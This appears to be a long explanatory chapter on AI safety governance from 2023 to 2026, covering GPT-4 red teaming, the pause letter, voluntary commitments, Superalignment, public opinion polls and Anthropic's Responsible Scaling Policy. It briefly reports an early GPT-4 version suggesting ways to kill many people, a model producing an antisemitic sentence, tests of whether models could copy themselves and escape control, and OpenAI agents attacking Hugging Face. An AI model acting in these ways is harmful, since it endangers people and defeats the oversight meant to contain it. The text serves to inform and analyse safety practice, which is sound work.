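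More than 50 experts in fields such as chemistry, nuclear risk, law and healthcare helped OpenAI study the model. Much of their work was red teaming, which means attacking a system as an adversary would to find its flaws. They tested early versions with few safeguards and later versions with more. When asked how to kill the most people with one dollar, an early version offered suggestions, while the released version refused. But the released version still wrote an antisemitic sentence when asked for one that Twitter would not take down. OpenAI published this failure alongside the successes and described its safeguards as limited and, in some cases, "brittle".

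The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself and gather resources without human help. The work on GPT-2 had included no similar test. Turing had suggested keeping machines subservient by turning off the power, but that would not stop a program that could copy itself onto other computers. The center concluded that GPT-4 probably could not do this yet. OpenAI called the evaluation preliminary and the risk speculative.

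OpenAI chose the experts itself. It acknowledged that they typically had ties to English-speaking Western countries, and that its way of finding them probably favoured the risks that academics and AI companies already had in mind. In response to the tests, OpenAI trained the model to refuse many of the requests that had worked on early versions. But it did not announce beforehand what result would stop the release, just as it had set no threshold for GPT-2.

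### The request for a pause

On 22 March 2023, days after GPT-4's release, the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the mild 2015 letter, published a much more demanding one. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause was to begin immediately, be public and verifiable, and include every key developer. The letter urged governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories could not arrange this quickly.

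During the pause, laboratories and independent experts were to write shared safety protocols, checked by outside auditors, that would make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The institute explained in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that other AI research could continue and existing products could stay on the market.

More than 1,100 people, including Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, had signed the letter by the time Fortune (2023) covered it a week later. The Future of Life Institute also promoted Yoshua Bengio's signature. Bengio is one of the most cited researchers in AI. By August 2026, the total had reached 31,810.

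The signatories cited OpenAI's own recent statement that it might at some point be important to get independent review before training future systems, and for the most advanced projects to limit how fast they increased their computing power. They wrote, "We agree. That point is now."

No laboratory announced the six-month pause, and no government imposed one. The letter's terms partly explain why. A laboratory that had not yet matched GPT-4 could keep training until it did, so the pause would at first have restricted mainly OpenAI, and its competitors could have used the six months to catch up. The signatories tried to address this by asking all the key developers to take part, but they had no way to check what a company was training or to decide whether a new system counted as more powerful than GPT-4. Joy and Kurzweil had disagreed in 2000 about whether developers could coordinate to hold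 back a technology, and in 2023 nobody with the power to coordinate them made a serious attempt to do so.

The precedents in the letter's notes, which include human cloning and eugenics, also made its chances of success look better than they were. Unlike those two, AI was a growing business with several well-funded companies competing for customers. Musk himself announced a new AI company, xAI, less than four months after the letter appeared.

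### One sentence about extinction

The companies' leaders were more willing to sign a warning that did not require them to act. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that hundreds of researchers and public figures had signed. The signatories said that the world should make it a priority to reduce the risk of AI wiping out humanity, as it should with pandemics and nuclear war.

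The heads of three frontier developers signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*: Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, which former OpenAI researchers had founded. Amodei was also first author on *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, the 2016 paper about accidents such as those a cleaning robot might cause. Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, signed too, as did senior people at Microsoft, but Meta's executives did not.

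The organisers kept the statement short to make it easier for people to voice a concern they already had, and to show them how many others shared it. In the *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, compared reducing the risk from AI with reducing the risk of nuclear war, on which the world had successfully cooperated.

The statement succeeded on its own terms, because after May 2023 nobody could plausibly claim that fear of AI came only from people who didn't build it. But the organisers secured this agreement much as those of the 2015 letter had, by leaving out anything a company might refuse to do. None of the three company heads who signed the statement had signed the request for a pause. Cooperation on nuclear weapons depended on treaties and inspectors, whereas the statement required no action, so an executive could sign it and still approve a larger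 training run without contradicting it.

### Eight promises to the White House

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI accepted the eight voluntary commitments in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). They promised to have internal and external testers attack their models before major public releases, share information about risks, protect unreleased weights from theft, and reward people who reported flaws. They also promised to make AI-generated sound and images recognisable, publish reports on what their models could and could not do, study harms such as bias, and apply AI to problems such as cancer and climate change.

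The tests were to cover biological, chemical and radiological weapons, hacking, tool use, self-replication and bias. OpenAI had already reported on much the same subjects in its GPT-4 system card, so it was largely committing to continue an existing practice. The other companies may have had to change more.

The commitments were weaker than they sounded in two ways. Those that mentioned particular models applied only to models more powerful than any then released, which excluded GPT-4. The companies also agreed to test their models but made no commitment about what they would do if a test went badly. They tried to fill this gap with the first safety frameworks, beginning with Anthropic's that September. The White House called the commitments a first step and said that managing the risks would require new laws.

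The White House (2023) announced a second group of eight companies in September, including IBM and Nvidia, and Apple joined in July 2024. For the September group, the government changed the comparison from the most powerful model in the industry to each company's own most powerful model.

### How well the companies kept the promises

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no questions and assessed all 16 companies on them. A company received a point only if its own publications up to 31 December 2024 contained sufficient evidence. Two of the researchers independently scored each of the 480 company-question pairs, agreed on about three quarters of them, and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

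The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%), Microsoft (73%), and Amazon and Meta (67% each). Apple scored lowest at 13%, although it had signed a year later than most. The results on individual questions are more informative than the totals. The counts below come from Wang and colleagues.

| What the company had to show | Companies that showed it (of 16) |
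|---|---|
| Reports on what its models can do | 16 |
| Membership of a forum for sharing information | 16 |
| Reports on uses that are inappropriate | 15 |
| Information shared with other companies | 9 |
| Non-public information shared with the government | 2 |
| Red teaming of all the listed risks | 2 |
| A trust and safety team with real resources or authority | 2 |
| A programme to detect insider threats | 1 |

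Every company described what its models could do, which it would probably have done anyway to sell them. Far fewer could show work that was expensive or inconvenient. The average score for protecting model weights was only 17%, and eleven companies scored zero. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute, a government body, examine their models directly. The highest average, 92% for marking AI-generated sound and images, is misleading because half of the companies made no models that generate sound or images and mostly received the points automatically.

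The scores measure disclosure more than conduct. A company that protects its model weights well has a good reason to keep the details private, and only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish reports. Some points were also easy to earn. Meta received the point for protecting children because it worked with child-protection organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child abuse.

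It is even harder to know whether the promises changed anything, because there are no scores from before July 2023 to compare with. The seven original signatories averaged 69%, compared with about 45% for the September group, but Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments were a better fit for the earlier companies' existing practices. They recommend that future commitments specify what would count as fulfilling them, and that companies report on what they have done after about six months.

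### The summit at Bletchley Park

On 1 and 2 November 2023, Britain hosted the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, where Turing and Good had broken German codes. The UK government (2023) announced that 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union had agreed on a shared understanding of the risks from frontier AI. The text they adopted, *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), opens with the benefits of AI and then turns to the need for safety.

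The declaration from the 2023 UK AI Safety Summit acknowledged that AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", according to Chambers in Technology Record, who also reports that executives from Microsoft, Amazon, Google and OpenAI attended the summit. Hughes (2023), in *UK AI Safety Summit*, wrote that the declaration committed the participating countries to manage the risks jointly, but it didn't place a duty on any company.

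The summit mattered more for the institutions around it than for its declaration. Britain and the United States both announced government institutes to test advanced models, and OpenAI and Anthropic later signed agreements with the American institute that went beyond anything in the declaration. The governments also agreed to meet again, first with South Korea as co-host and then in France. At the Seoul meeting in 2024, companies made new promises about safety frameworks.

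### The team that was promised a fifth of the computers

On 5 July 2023, before any of these meetings, OpenAI made the most specific promise of the year. In the announcement, *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and head of alignment Jan Leike wrote that AI far more intelligent than people could arrive within the decade and might lead to human extinction. They admitted that nobody knew how to control it. Models are usually trained to behave by having people judge their answers, and people cannot reliably judge the work of a system much smarter than they are.

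Sutskever and Leike planned to build an AI system about as good at alignment research as a human, and then run it on a vast scale to work on controlling stronger systems. The plan partly repeated Good's hope that an intelligent machine would explain how to keep it under control, but it was more careful because they proposed to check the machine first. Other AI systems would help people evaluate work that was too difficult for them to evaluate alone, and automated searches would look for bad behaviour and for worrying signs inside the model. The researchers would also deliberately train misaligned models to test whether their methods caught them. OpenAI gave itself four years to solve the core technical problems, and promised that over this period it would devote to the work 20% of the computing power it had secured so far.

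The commitment was less generous than it first appears. The 20% was of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so if the company doubled its supply, the same amount would be 10% of the total. The wording did not specify how the company would spread the amount over four years. OpenAI also expected other teams to contribute to the work, so it could have counted their computing power toward the 20%.

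OpenAI never came near the 20% figure, however the promise was interpreted, according to Kahn's (2024) *Fortune* article, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*. Kahn relied on six unnamed people familiar with the team, who told him that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down requests for more chips. The team did publish a paper in December 2023 on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one source said the shortage had prevented more ambitious work.

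Five of Kahn's sources said the shortage worsened after November 2023, when the board of OpenAI's non-profit dismissed Altman and then reinstated him after the staff rebelled. Sutskever had voted for the dismissal and never returned to work, so the team lost the one person with enough influence to argue for its share. Another source said the problems had existed from the start. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment, and his sources had reasons to be unhappy with the company, but their account matches Leike's public statements.

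Leike and Sutskever resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team of about 25 people less than a year after announcing it. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Goldman and Kahn (2024), in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*, report that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its priorities for quite some time. Sutskever, by contrast, said he was confident that OpenAI would build AGI that was "both safe and beneficial". Another researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, said he had quit after gradually losing trust in the leadership's ability to handle AGI responsibly.

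At the time, polite farewells from departing OpenAI employees were weak evidence of what they thought of the company. OpenAI required them to sign an agreement not to criticise it, and those who refused or broke the agreement risked losing shares they had already earned. When this became public, Altman said that he was embarrassed, that he had not known about the provision, that OpenAI had never enforced it, and that the company was changing its paperwork.

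Altman and Brockman thanked Leike and did not directly dispute what he had said about computing power. They wrote, in posts quoted in Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024), that safety work had to keep up with each new model and that delaying releases to meet the company's safety standard was acceptable. They also favoured rigorous testing of the models under development over theoretical work on far stronger ones.

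OpenAI said it had moved the researchers into its wider research division. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, was open to the change but thought critics had good reason to be sceptical. Safety researchers who work beside the people building a model may well have more influence on it than a separate team. Still, OpenAI could have reorganised the staff without withholding the computing power, and it had presented the team's task as one nobody yet knew how to do. Fortune (2024) reported that by August 2024 around half of OpenAI's safety-focused staff had left within months. Leike and John Schulman, one of OpenAI's co-founders, went to Anthropic.

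### Are the warnings hype?

The Los Angeles Times (2023) questioned in a headline whether the extinction statement was a marketing ploy. On this view, warning that a product might end the world implies that it is very powerful, which may make customers and investors want it more. Others suspected regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. An established company can pay for licences, audits and lawyers that a start-up can't afford, and it might also persuade a government to ban models that anyone can download for free. Axios noted that some critics think doomsday scenarios mostly flatter the researchers who describe them, while drawing attention away from discrimination, scams and lost jobs.

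Critics of the companies could point to several events of 2023. The heads of the three companies signed the extinction statement, which required nothing of them, but not the letter calling for a six-month pause. Two weeks before the statement, Altman told a US Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license the most capable models, which OpenAI was well placed to build. OpenAI then promised a fifth of its computing power to work on preventing a catastrophe but, according to its own staff, did not provide it. In October 2024 the company was valued at $157 billion. LeCun accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei in October 2023 of lobbying on a massive scale, and feared that their campaign would leave AI in the hands of a few companies.

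LeCun also had a commercial interest. His employer, Meta, gave away the weights of its models, and rules against doing so would have hurt the company. That does not make him wrong, but if a commercial interest is enough to discredit warnings about AI, it should discredit his reassurances too.

The companies did not invent the fear. Wiener had no product to sell in 1960, and Legg named AI as his number one risk in 2011, long before there was a market for chatbots. More than 100 professors of AI signed the extinction statement, and most of them did not run a company that would gain from it. This is a good reason to take the danger seriously, but it reveals little about the executives' motives, because they could sincerely believe in the danger and also notice that talking about it is good for business.

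The hype theory also fits the GPT-4 system card badly. OpenAI reported that the model probably could not replicate on its own and that its hacking skills were not vastly better than those of earlier models, and it devoted pages to mundane faults such as bias and invented facts. An advertiser would have emphasized the risk of escape. The 2024 resignations are also hard to explain as hype. Some of the people who resigned put valuable shares at risk by speaking, which people rarely do for a marketing campaign they know to be false. Leike's move to a competitor makes his example slightly weaker evidence, but it doesn't explain why he had worried about the problem for years beforehand.

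Regulatory capture is harder to dismiss, because it depends on how the rules work and does not require anyone to be insincere. A licence with a high fixed cost protects large companies whatever their motives, while a rule that applies only above a high level of capability mostly burdens the leading companies. The original White House commitments applied only above such a level, and because they were voluntary, they kept nobody out of the market. However, the six highest scorers in the study by Wang and colleagues were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that four of them founded in the same month as the commitments. They may have scored well because they cared more, or because the government had asked for what they were already doing.

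Much of the public evidence fits either reading, so more signed statements won't help to decide between them. Stronger evidence would be a company holding back a finished product after a bad test result, and continuing to do so while it lost revenue and a rival sold something similar. The loss would have to be real, because limited access can be a form of publicity, as critics of GPT-2 pointed out. Internal budgets and emails are also useful, because a company has less reason to perform for its own staff. The best internal evidence from these years is the computing budget for Superalignment, which counts heavily against OpenAI's seriousness, though not against that of the people who asked for the computers.

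Lobbying would be the most direct test of regulatory capture. The Information reported in July 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic, despite their leaders' mutual dislike, had formed an alliance in Washington for "self-preservation" while the Trump administration completed its framework for regulating frontier AI. Companies would do this whether they wanted protection from competitors or believed their own warnings. The wording they ask for in private would help show which motive is stronger. A company that wants safety should be willing to accept independent audits and legal liability even where smaller competitors are exempt, whereas one that wants protection will prefer requirements that it already meets and newcomers cannot afford.

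## Public opinion on AI risk

Public pressure could make a developer act on its own warnings even if its leaders did not believe them. Customers can leave, staff can resign, and voters can elect people who will regulate the company. The strength of that pressure depends on what people are worried about, which polls often obscure by counting people who fear for their jobs together with people who fear extinction.

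### How concern has moved since 2021

Since 2021, Pew Research Center (2026), a non-partisan American polling organisation, has asked adults how "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes them feel. They can answer that they are more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. Pew varies the order of the first two answers to avoid favouring either. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (Pew Research Center, 2026) reports the latest survey, which polled 3,488 adults from 22 to 28 June 2026 and has a margin of error of 1.8 percentage points. The yearly percentages below come from *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (Pew Research Center, 2026), which counts independents who lean towards a party as its supporters.

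| Year | More concerned | Equally concerned and excited | More excited | Republicans more concerned | Democrats more concerned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37 | 45 | 18 | 45 | 31 |
| 2022 | 38 | 46 | 15 | 45 | 31 |
| 2023 | 52 | 36 | 10 | 59 | 46 |
| 2024 | 51 | 38 | 11 | 55 | 46 |
| 2025 | 50 | 38 | 10 | 50 | 51 |
| 2026 | 52 | 37 | 9 | 49 | 56 |

Almost the whole rise came between the 2022 and 2023 waves, as people got to know ChatGPT, the chatbot OpenAI released in November 2022. The national figure has barely moved since then, although the models have improved enormously. However, Democrats have replaced Republicans as the more concerned party. Concern rose from 45% in 2023 to 63% in 2026 among liberal Democrats and fell by 14 points among conservative Republicans. Both groups were responding to the same technology, so party loyalty probably explains much of the change, particularly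 as President Trump has championed the industry. Concern has also kept rising among adults under 30, and in June 2026 a majority of them (55%) were more concerned than excited for the first time.

Respondents are not asked what concerns them, so someone tired of machine-written articles may give the same answer as someone who expects a catastrophe. The results of the June wave also cannot reflect the events of the following months, when OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face and staff at Anthropic warned publicly that AI might kill everyone.

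Americans are more worried about AI than people in many of the 24 other countries Pew had surveyed, according to *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* (Faverio and Kikuchi, 2026). A later Pew survey of 37 countries found a mixture of concern and excitement but pessimism about jobs and inequality, according to *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026). These findings compare countries, so they do not show whether concern outside the United States has risen since 2021.

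### What AI researchers expect

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, runs a repeated survey of AI researchers rather than the general public. The survey is not limited to Americans. AI Impacts' *FAQ* lists waves in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The 2022 wave had about 700 participants who had published at two leading venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2023 wave, which had 2,778 participants from six venues.

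The most quoted survey question is about the probability that future advances in AI will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". In 2023, 1,321 researchers answered the question with this wording, giving a median estimate of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). These estimates include futures in which people survive but permanently lose control of their affairs.

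Researchers answered the fourth wave of AI Impacts' survey in December 2024, and AI Impacts published the results in September 2026. Portfolio's Hungarian report on the results, *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), says that AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations, received 2,052 replies and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. The median answer to the extinction question had doubled to 10%.

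That doubling overstates the change in opinion, since the mean rose by only about two points, to 18.3%. People tend to estimate probabilities in round numbers. Across three wordings of the question, 51% of the researchers answered 10% or more, so the median was at the edge of that group, and a small shift in opinion could have moved it from one round number to the next. The mean is higher than the median because some researchers are far more worried, with 26% putting the chance at 25% or more.

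The low response rate is a bigger problem, because researchers who worry about AI may be more willing to answer a survey about it. Self-selection can distort such figures badly. People who had chosen to attend an event on the subject at Harvard gave a mean of 50.5% when they answered an adapted version of the question beforehand. AI Impacts invited researchers based on their publications, so its sample should be much less skewed. AI Impacts thinks staff at frontier developers are probably underrepresented, because their companies now publish less at the venues it draws its list from.

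The results appeared in the same month as resignations and warnings at Anthropic, but the answers were more than 18 months old by then and could not reflect anything that happened in 2026. They are good evidence that the worry is older than those events, as Portfolio points out, but they don't reliably show what researchers think now.

The researchers' forecasts also moved earlier. In 2016 they gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2061. By the 2024 survey, that date had moved to 2042. But when AI Impacts asked when machines could take over every occupation, the date was 2098, even though a machine that beats people at every task should presumably be able to do every job. The answers to these two similar questions are 56 years apart, so neither date deserves much confidence.

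The researchers also disagreed about the pace of AI development. When asked which pace would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34% chose a faster one, 34% a slower one and 29% the current one. But 72% wanted more research on AI safety.

### Jobs, catastrophe and priorities

Job loss was already one of the main reasons Americans were concerned about AI in 2021, according to Pew Research Center. In June 2026, 71% of American adults expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. The increase came from Democrats, among whom the share rose from 58% to 75%. Among Republicans, it fell from 70% to 68%.

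In the AI Impacts survey, researchers' most common concern was that AI would make it easier to spread false information, such as deepfakes, which 83% saw as a substantial or extreme cause for concern. The figure was 77% for large-scale manipulation of public opinion and 46% for a powerful AI with badly set goals. Portfolio also mentions a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. This is consistent with the 10% median, because a person can take a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe seriously and still worry more about something that is already happening.

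In an October 2025 YouGov poll of 1,770 American adults for Yahoo News, 53% said AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity (SmarterArticles, *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction*, 2026). In a Politico poll of 2,064 adults from 13 to 15 September 2026, 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one (The Blaze, *Poll*, 2026). In the same poll, 48% favoured a pause in AI development and 31% opposed it.

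Those three answers to Politico's question add up to 63%, but this is not a rise from 53%, because the two polls asked different questions. Someone who puts the chance at one in ten could fairly call that a moderate risk and also call the outcome unlikely. Politico also conducted its poll during heavy news coverage of Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic. He had resigned on 8 September and accused both companies of acting irresponsibly.

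People's use of chatbots suggests that their fear is not very urgent. Of the chatbot users in the YouGov survey, 85% found the tools at least somewhat helpful. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports that by February 2026 about half of American adults used chatbots and roughly a quarter used them daily. Users may not quite believe their answer about extinction, or they may reasonably think that giving up a chatbot would not prevent it. Either way, developers would see little sign of alarm in their sales alone.

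AI also ranks low among voters' priorities. Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026) found in the autumn that 44% of registered voters called AI very important to their vote, compared with 84% for the economy. AI ranked eleventh of 16 issues, just behind gun policy. The share calling it very important was 54% among supporters of Democratic candidates and 34% among supporters of Republican candidates.

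### AI in the 2026 midterm elections

The polling company SSRS surveyed more than 100,000 voters in the US congressional elections of 3 November 2026 for the Associated Press and the main television networks. About six in ten said that AI would hurt society more than help it, and about a quarter called AI a "crucial" factor in their vote (Boston 25 News, *Inflation, tariffs and a voter revolt*, 2026). Nine in ten said the cost of living was a crucial or major factor.

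Nazzaro and Frazin report in *Voters fiercely reject data centers* that 23% of voters in NBC's exit poll called data centres crucial and another 33% called them a major factor. The Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* says "AI and data centers" influenced 56% of voters, which is probably the sum of those two figures. If so, the poll doesn't show how many voters had AI itself in mind and how many were thinking of a data centre near their home.

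Voters approved 40 of 41 local and state measures to limit data centres or related construction, according to Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), an article by survey researchers. In the researchers' August survey of 1,000 adults, 65% opposed having a data centre in their community. When asked for reasons, 28% of respondents mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life, 13% distrust of AI or the industry, and 10% the cost of utilities. The votes on data centres are therefore weak evidence that people fear what AI models might do.

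The same researchers suggest that the issue helped the Democrats. Of those who opposed data centres, 48% planned to vote for the Democratic candidate for the House and 25% for the Republican. The link remained after the researchers controlled for party, ideology and demographics, but it is still a correlation. Voters also had other reasons to vote against the Republicans, as about two thirds of voters blamed Trump's policies for inflation. The issue may have mattered more where candidates built campaigns around it, as Sherrod Brown did in winning the Ohio Senate race and Gina Hinojosa did in winning the race for governor of Texas.

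The AI industry funded groups on both sides of the debate over regulation. Leading the Future, which wants light regulation and whose main donors include OpenAI president Greg Brockman, spent at least $54 million. Public First, which wants stricter rules, spent more than $63 million, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026). Anthropic provided half of the $80 million that its political committee had raised, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026).

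Leading the Future backed 48 candidates, of whom 41 won, and Public First backed 17, of whom ten won. These totals are a weak measure of influence because many of Leading the Future's candidates were in safe seats. Its clearest success came in June, when it spent $8 million to help defeat Alex Bores, who had written New York's AI law, in a Democratic primary. Public First had spent $15 million supporting him.

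### Whether public concern moves companies

Politicians responded to voters. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, had said that his state would be the "epicenter of AI development", but as opposition grew he announced a halt to new data centre permits, and he still lost to Hinojosa. In Florida, Byron Donalds endorsed state AI regulation even after Leading the Future had spent over $2 million on advertisements for him.

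There is much less evidence on developers. In the best example, Brockman had given Leading the Future $25 million and planned to give as much again, but he backed out of the second political donation in September after the campaign against Bores provoked what NDTV Profit calls "massive pushback" from OpenAI employees. His decision did not change how OpenAI trained, tested or released anything.

The industry's political groups also appear to have noticed the public mood. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) summarises an analysis by The Intercept, which found that the two largest networks put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general-election races. The Intercept attributes the retreat to the unpopularity of AI and data centres. That may be right, but it would mean the networks had changed their tactics rather than their aims.

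On 30 November, less than four weeks after the election, Anthropic announced that it would delay the release of a new model by six weeks and limit its own employees' use of it. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, mentions the voters' backlash as background, but the reasons he quotes from Amodei concern safeguards against misuse and unauthorised actions. A company that expects a less friendly Congress has a motive to look careful, but without a document or witness connecting the two events, their timing does not show that the election influenced the delay.

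The same caution applies to Amodei's September essay in favour of slowing development. The Blaze writes that warnings from current and former Anthropic employees prompted it. Amodei published it four days after Coxon resigned, but he may well have started writing it before then.

Pew's series allows a rougher test, because if general concern drove the companies, their conduct should have changed most when concern did. Concern jumped between 2022 and 2023, and in 2023 the heads of three developers signed the statement on extinction and companies accepted the White House commitments, which is consistent with that explanation. But the training pauses and delays of 2026 came after three years in which the national figure had hardly moved. Developers can also influence public concern, since warnings from them and their staff give people reasons to worry.

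Developers have little reason to say that public pressure caused a delay, because calling it a safety decision sounds better than admitting a concession. The lack of such admissions is therefore only weak evidence that companies ignore public opinion. Staff probably have more influence than customers because there are few of them and they are hard to replace. Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind who puts the chance of extinction at 10% or more, said in an interview for the non-profit Palisade Research that he would leave if he did not believe his work directly reduced the risk, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. An employer that wants to keep people like him has to give them some reason to believe that.

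Voters can influence the companies mainly through legislation. Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, said in September that regulating AI would be a top priority for a Democratic majority. After the election, a spokesman for Leading the Future pointed out that a bill would need 60 votes in the Senate. Trump could also veto it.

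## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

No American law required frontier developers to hold back a dangerous model, so any limit had to come from the companies. Anthropic made the most detailed attempt to set one. Dario Amodei, who had led research at OpenAI, founded Anthropic in 2021 with his sister Daniela and several other former colleagues. The founders took the possibility of an AI catastrophe seriously from the start.

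### Why people who feared AI built it

Anthropic gave its reasons for building frontier models in *Core Views on AI Safety*, an essay from March 2023. It argued that some dangers appear only in very capable models, and that some remedies, such as having a model criticise its own answers, work only with such models. Researchers therefore need access to them to study either. Anthropic also expected others to develop powerful AI even if it didn't take part, and thought cautious developers should be among the leaders when that happened.

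Amodei adds an argument about competition that he calls the "race to the top". If a leading company adopts a demanding safety practice, customers and job applicants will ask its competitors why they haven't done the same. Amodei counts it as a success when the competitors copy the practice, even though the first company loses its advantage. His usual example is interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network, which other companies took up after Anthropic invested in it.

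Critics object that a new, well-funded developer speeds up the race it was meant to make safer, because it raises billions to train stronger models and gives its competitors a reason to hurry. The industry's history supports them, since people who distrusted the leading developer have repeatedly founded new competitors. OpenAI's founders wanted a counterweight to Google, Anthropic's founders left OpenAI, and Musk started xAI after he too fell out with OpenAI.

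Amodei replies that the race would go on without Anthropic, with one fewer company setting a good example. He has some evidence for this. In 2022 Anthropic had a working version of Claude, its language model, and kept it for safety research instead of releasing it, but the rush began anyway when OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. Anthropic then released Claude in March 2023, explaining that the gap between Claude and what was already public had narrowed. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) calls the company's latest product "the new leading model", and a company that says it leads can't also claim that it is only keeping up. Anthropic's case for existing therefore depends heavily on whether competitors copy its precautions, and the Responsible Scaling Policy was the main precaution it offered them.

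### Safety levels in version 1.0

Version 1.0 of the policy took effect on 19 September 2023 (Anthropic, 2023). The idea came from Paul Christiano and ARC Evals, the team at the Alignment Research Center that had tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself. ARC Evals later became the independent evaluator METR. The policy covered only catastrophes, which Anthropic defined as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage that a model directly caused and that would not have happened without it.

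In remarks for the summit at Bletchley Park, Anthropic compared AI development to a car industry in which each new car model had some chance of spontaneously gaining a dangerous power, such as firing a rocket boost. A carmaker would need to check each car for new powers and decide beforehand what to do if it found one. To do the same for AI, Anthropic created a series of AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on the biosafety levels that American laboratories use for dangerous organisms.

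| Level | What a model can do | What Anthropic promised |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing that could cause a catastrophe (a chess program, a language model from 2018) | No special measures |
| 2 (Claude 2, in 2023) | Shows early signs of dangerous knowledge, but too unreliably to be useful | Protect the weights from opportunistic thieves, train the model to refuse harmful requests, monitor for misuse |
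| 3 | Substantially raises the risk of catastrophic misuse, or shows early signs of being able to copy itself and survive | Make theft of the weights unlikely by anyone short of a state, and release the model only if expert red teams fail to get seriously dangerous help from it |
| 4 and above | Not yet defined | Define Level 4 before training a Level 3 model |

Anthropic separated the risk of possessing a model from the risk of letting people use it. A thief could misuse a dangerous model even if the company never released it, so Anthropic had to have the Level 3 security measures in place before training such a model. It did not need the measures against misuse by customers until release.

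The definition of Level 3 was strict in two ways. A model counted as Level 3 if it could do the dangerous thing after further work costing less than 1% of its training, because a thief could cheaply train it to stop refusing. Anthropic also measured the added danger against search engines and textbooks. It left other companies' language models out of the comparison so that developers couldn't excuse their own dangerous models by pointing to someone else's, in what Anthropic called a "race to the bottom".

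### The schedule of tests and the promise to pause

A developer usually can't stop training at the exact moment a model becomes dangerous, so Anthropic planned to set its tests to give a warning early, when a model had about a sixth of the effective compute needed to reach the next level. Effective compute combines the computing power used in training with improvements in method. Anthropic promised to run the tests each time effective compute had grown fourfold, and every three months to catch improvements made after training.

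In theory, this testing schedule gives a warning before a model becomes dangerous. Suppose a model would become dangerous at 600 units of effective compute, so the warning comes at 100. A model tested at 99 units passes. Anthropic tests it again before it exceeds 396 units, still well short of 600, and this time the model triggers the warning.

If the safeguards for the next level were ready at that point, Anthropic could apply them and continue training. If not, it had to pause and find out whether the alarm was false. If it was, Anthropic could write better tests and amend the policy before resuming. Otherwise, it could not resume until it had defined the next level and put the security measures in place. If a model had already exceeded the level during training, Anthropic would lock down the weights and its executives would consider deleting them.

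The policy was an if-then commitment, a promise that if a model can do a certain thing, the developer will first have a certain safeguard in place. Anthropic backed this with a promise to pause training or delay release whenever its ability to build models outran its ability to protect them. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic's statement for the British government, called the promise to pause or delay perhaps the most notable aspect of the policy. The company also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

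This went well beyond what the company had promised the White House two months earlier. But Anthropic set and graded the tests itself. It could also change them with its board's approval, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders that helps choose the board. Anthropic also kept an exception for extreme emergencies, such as a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe with AI.

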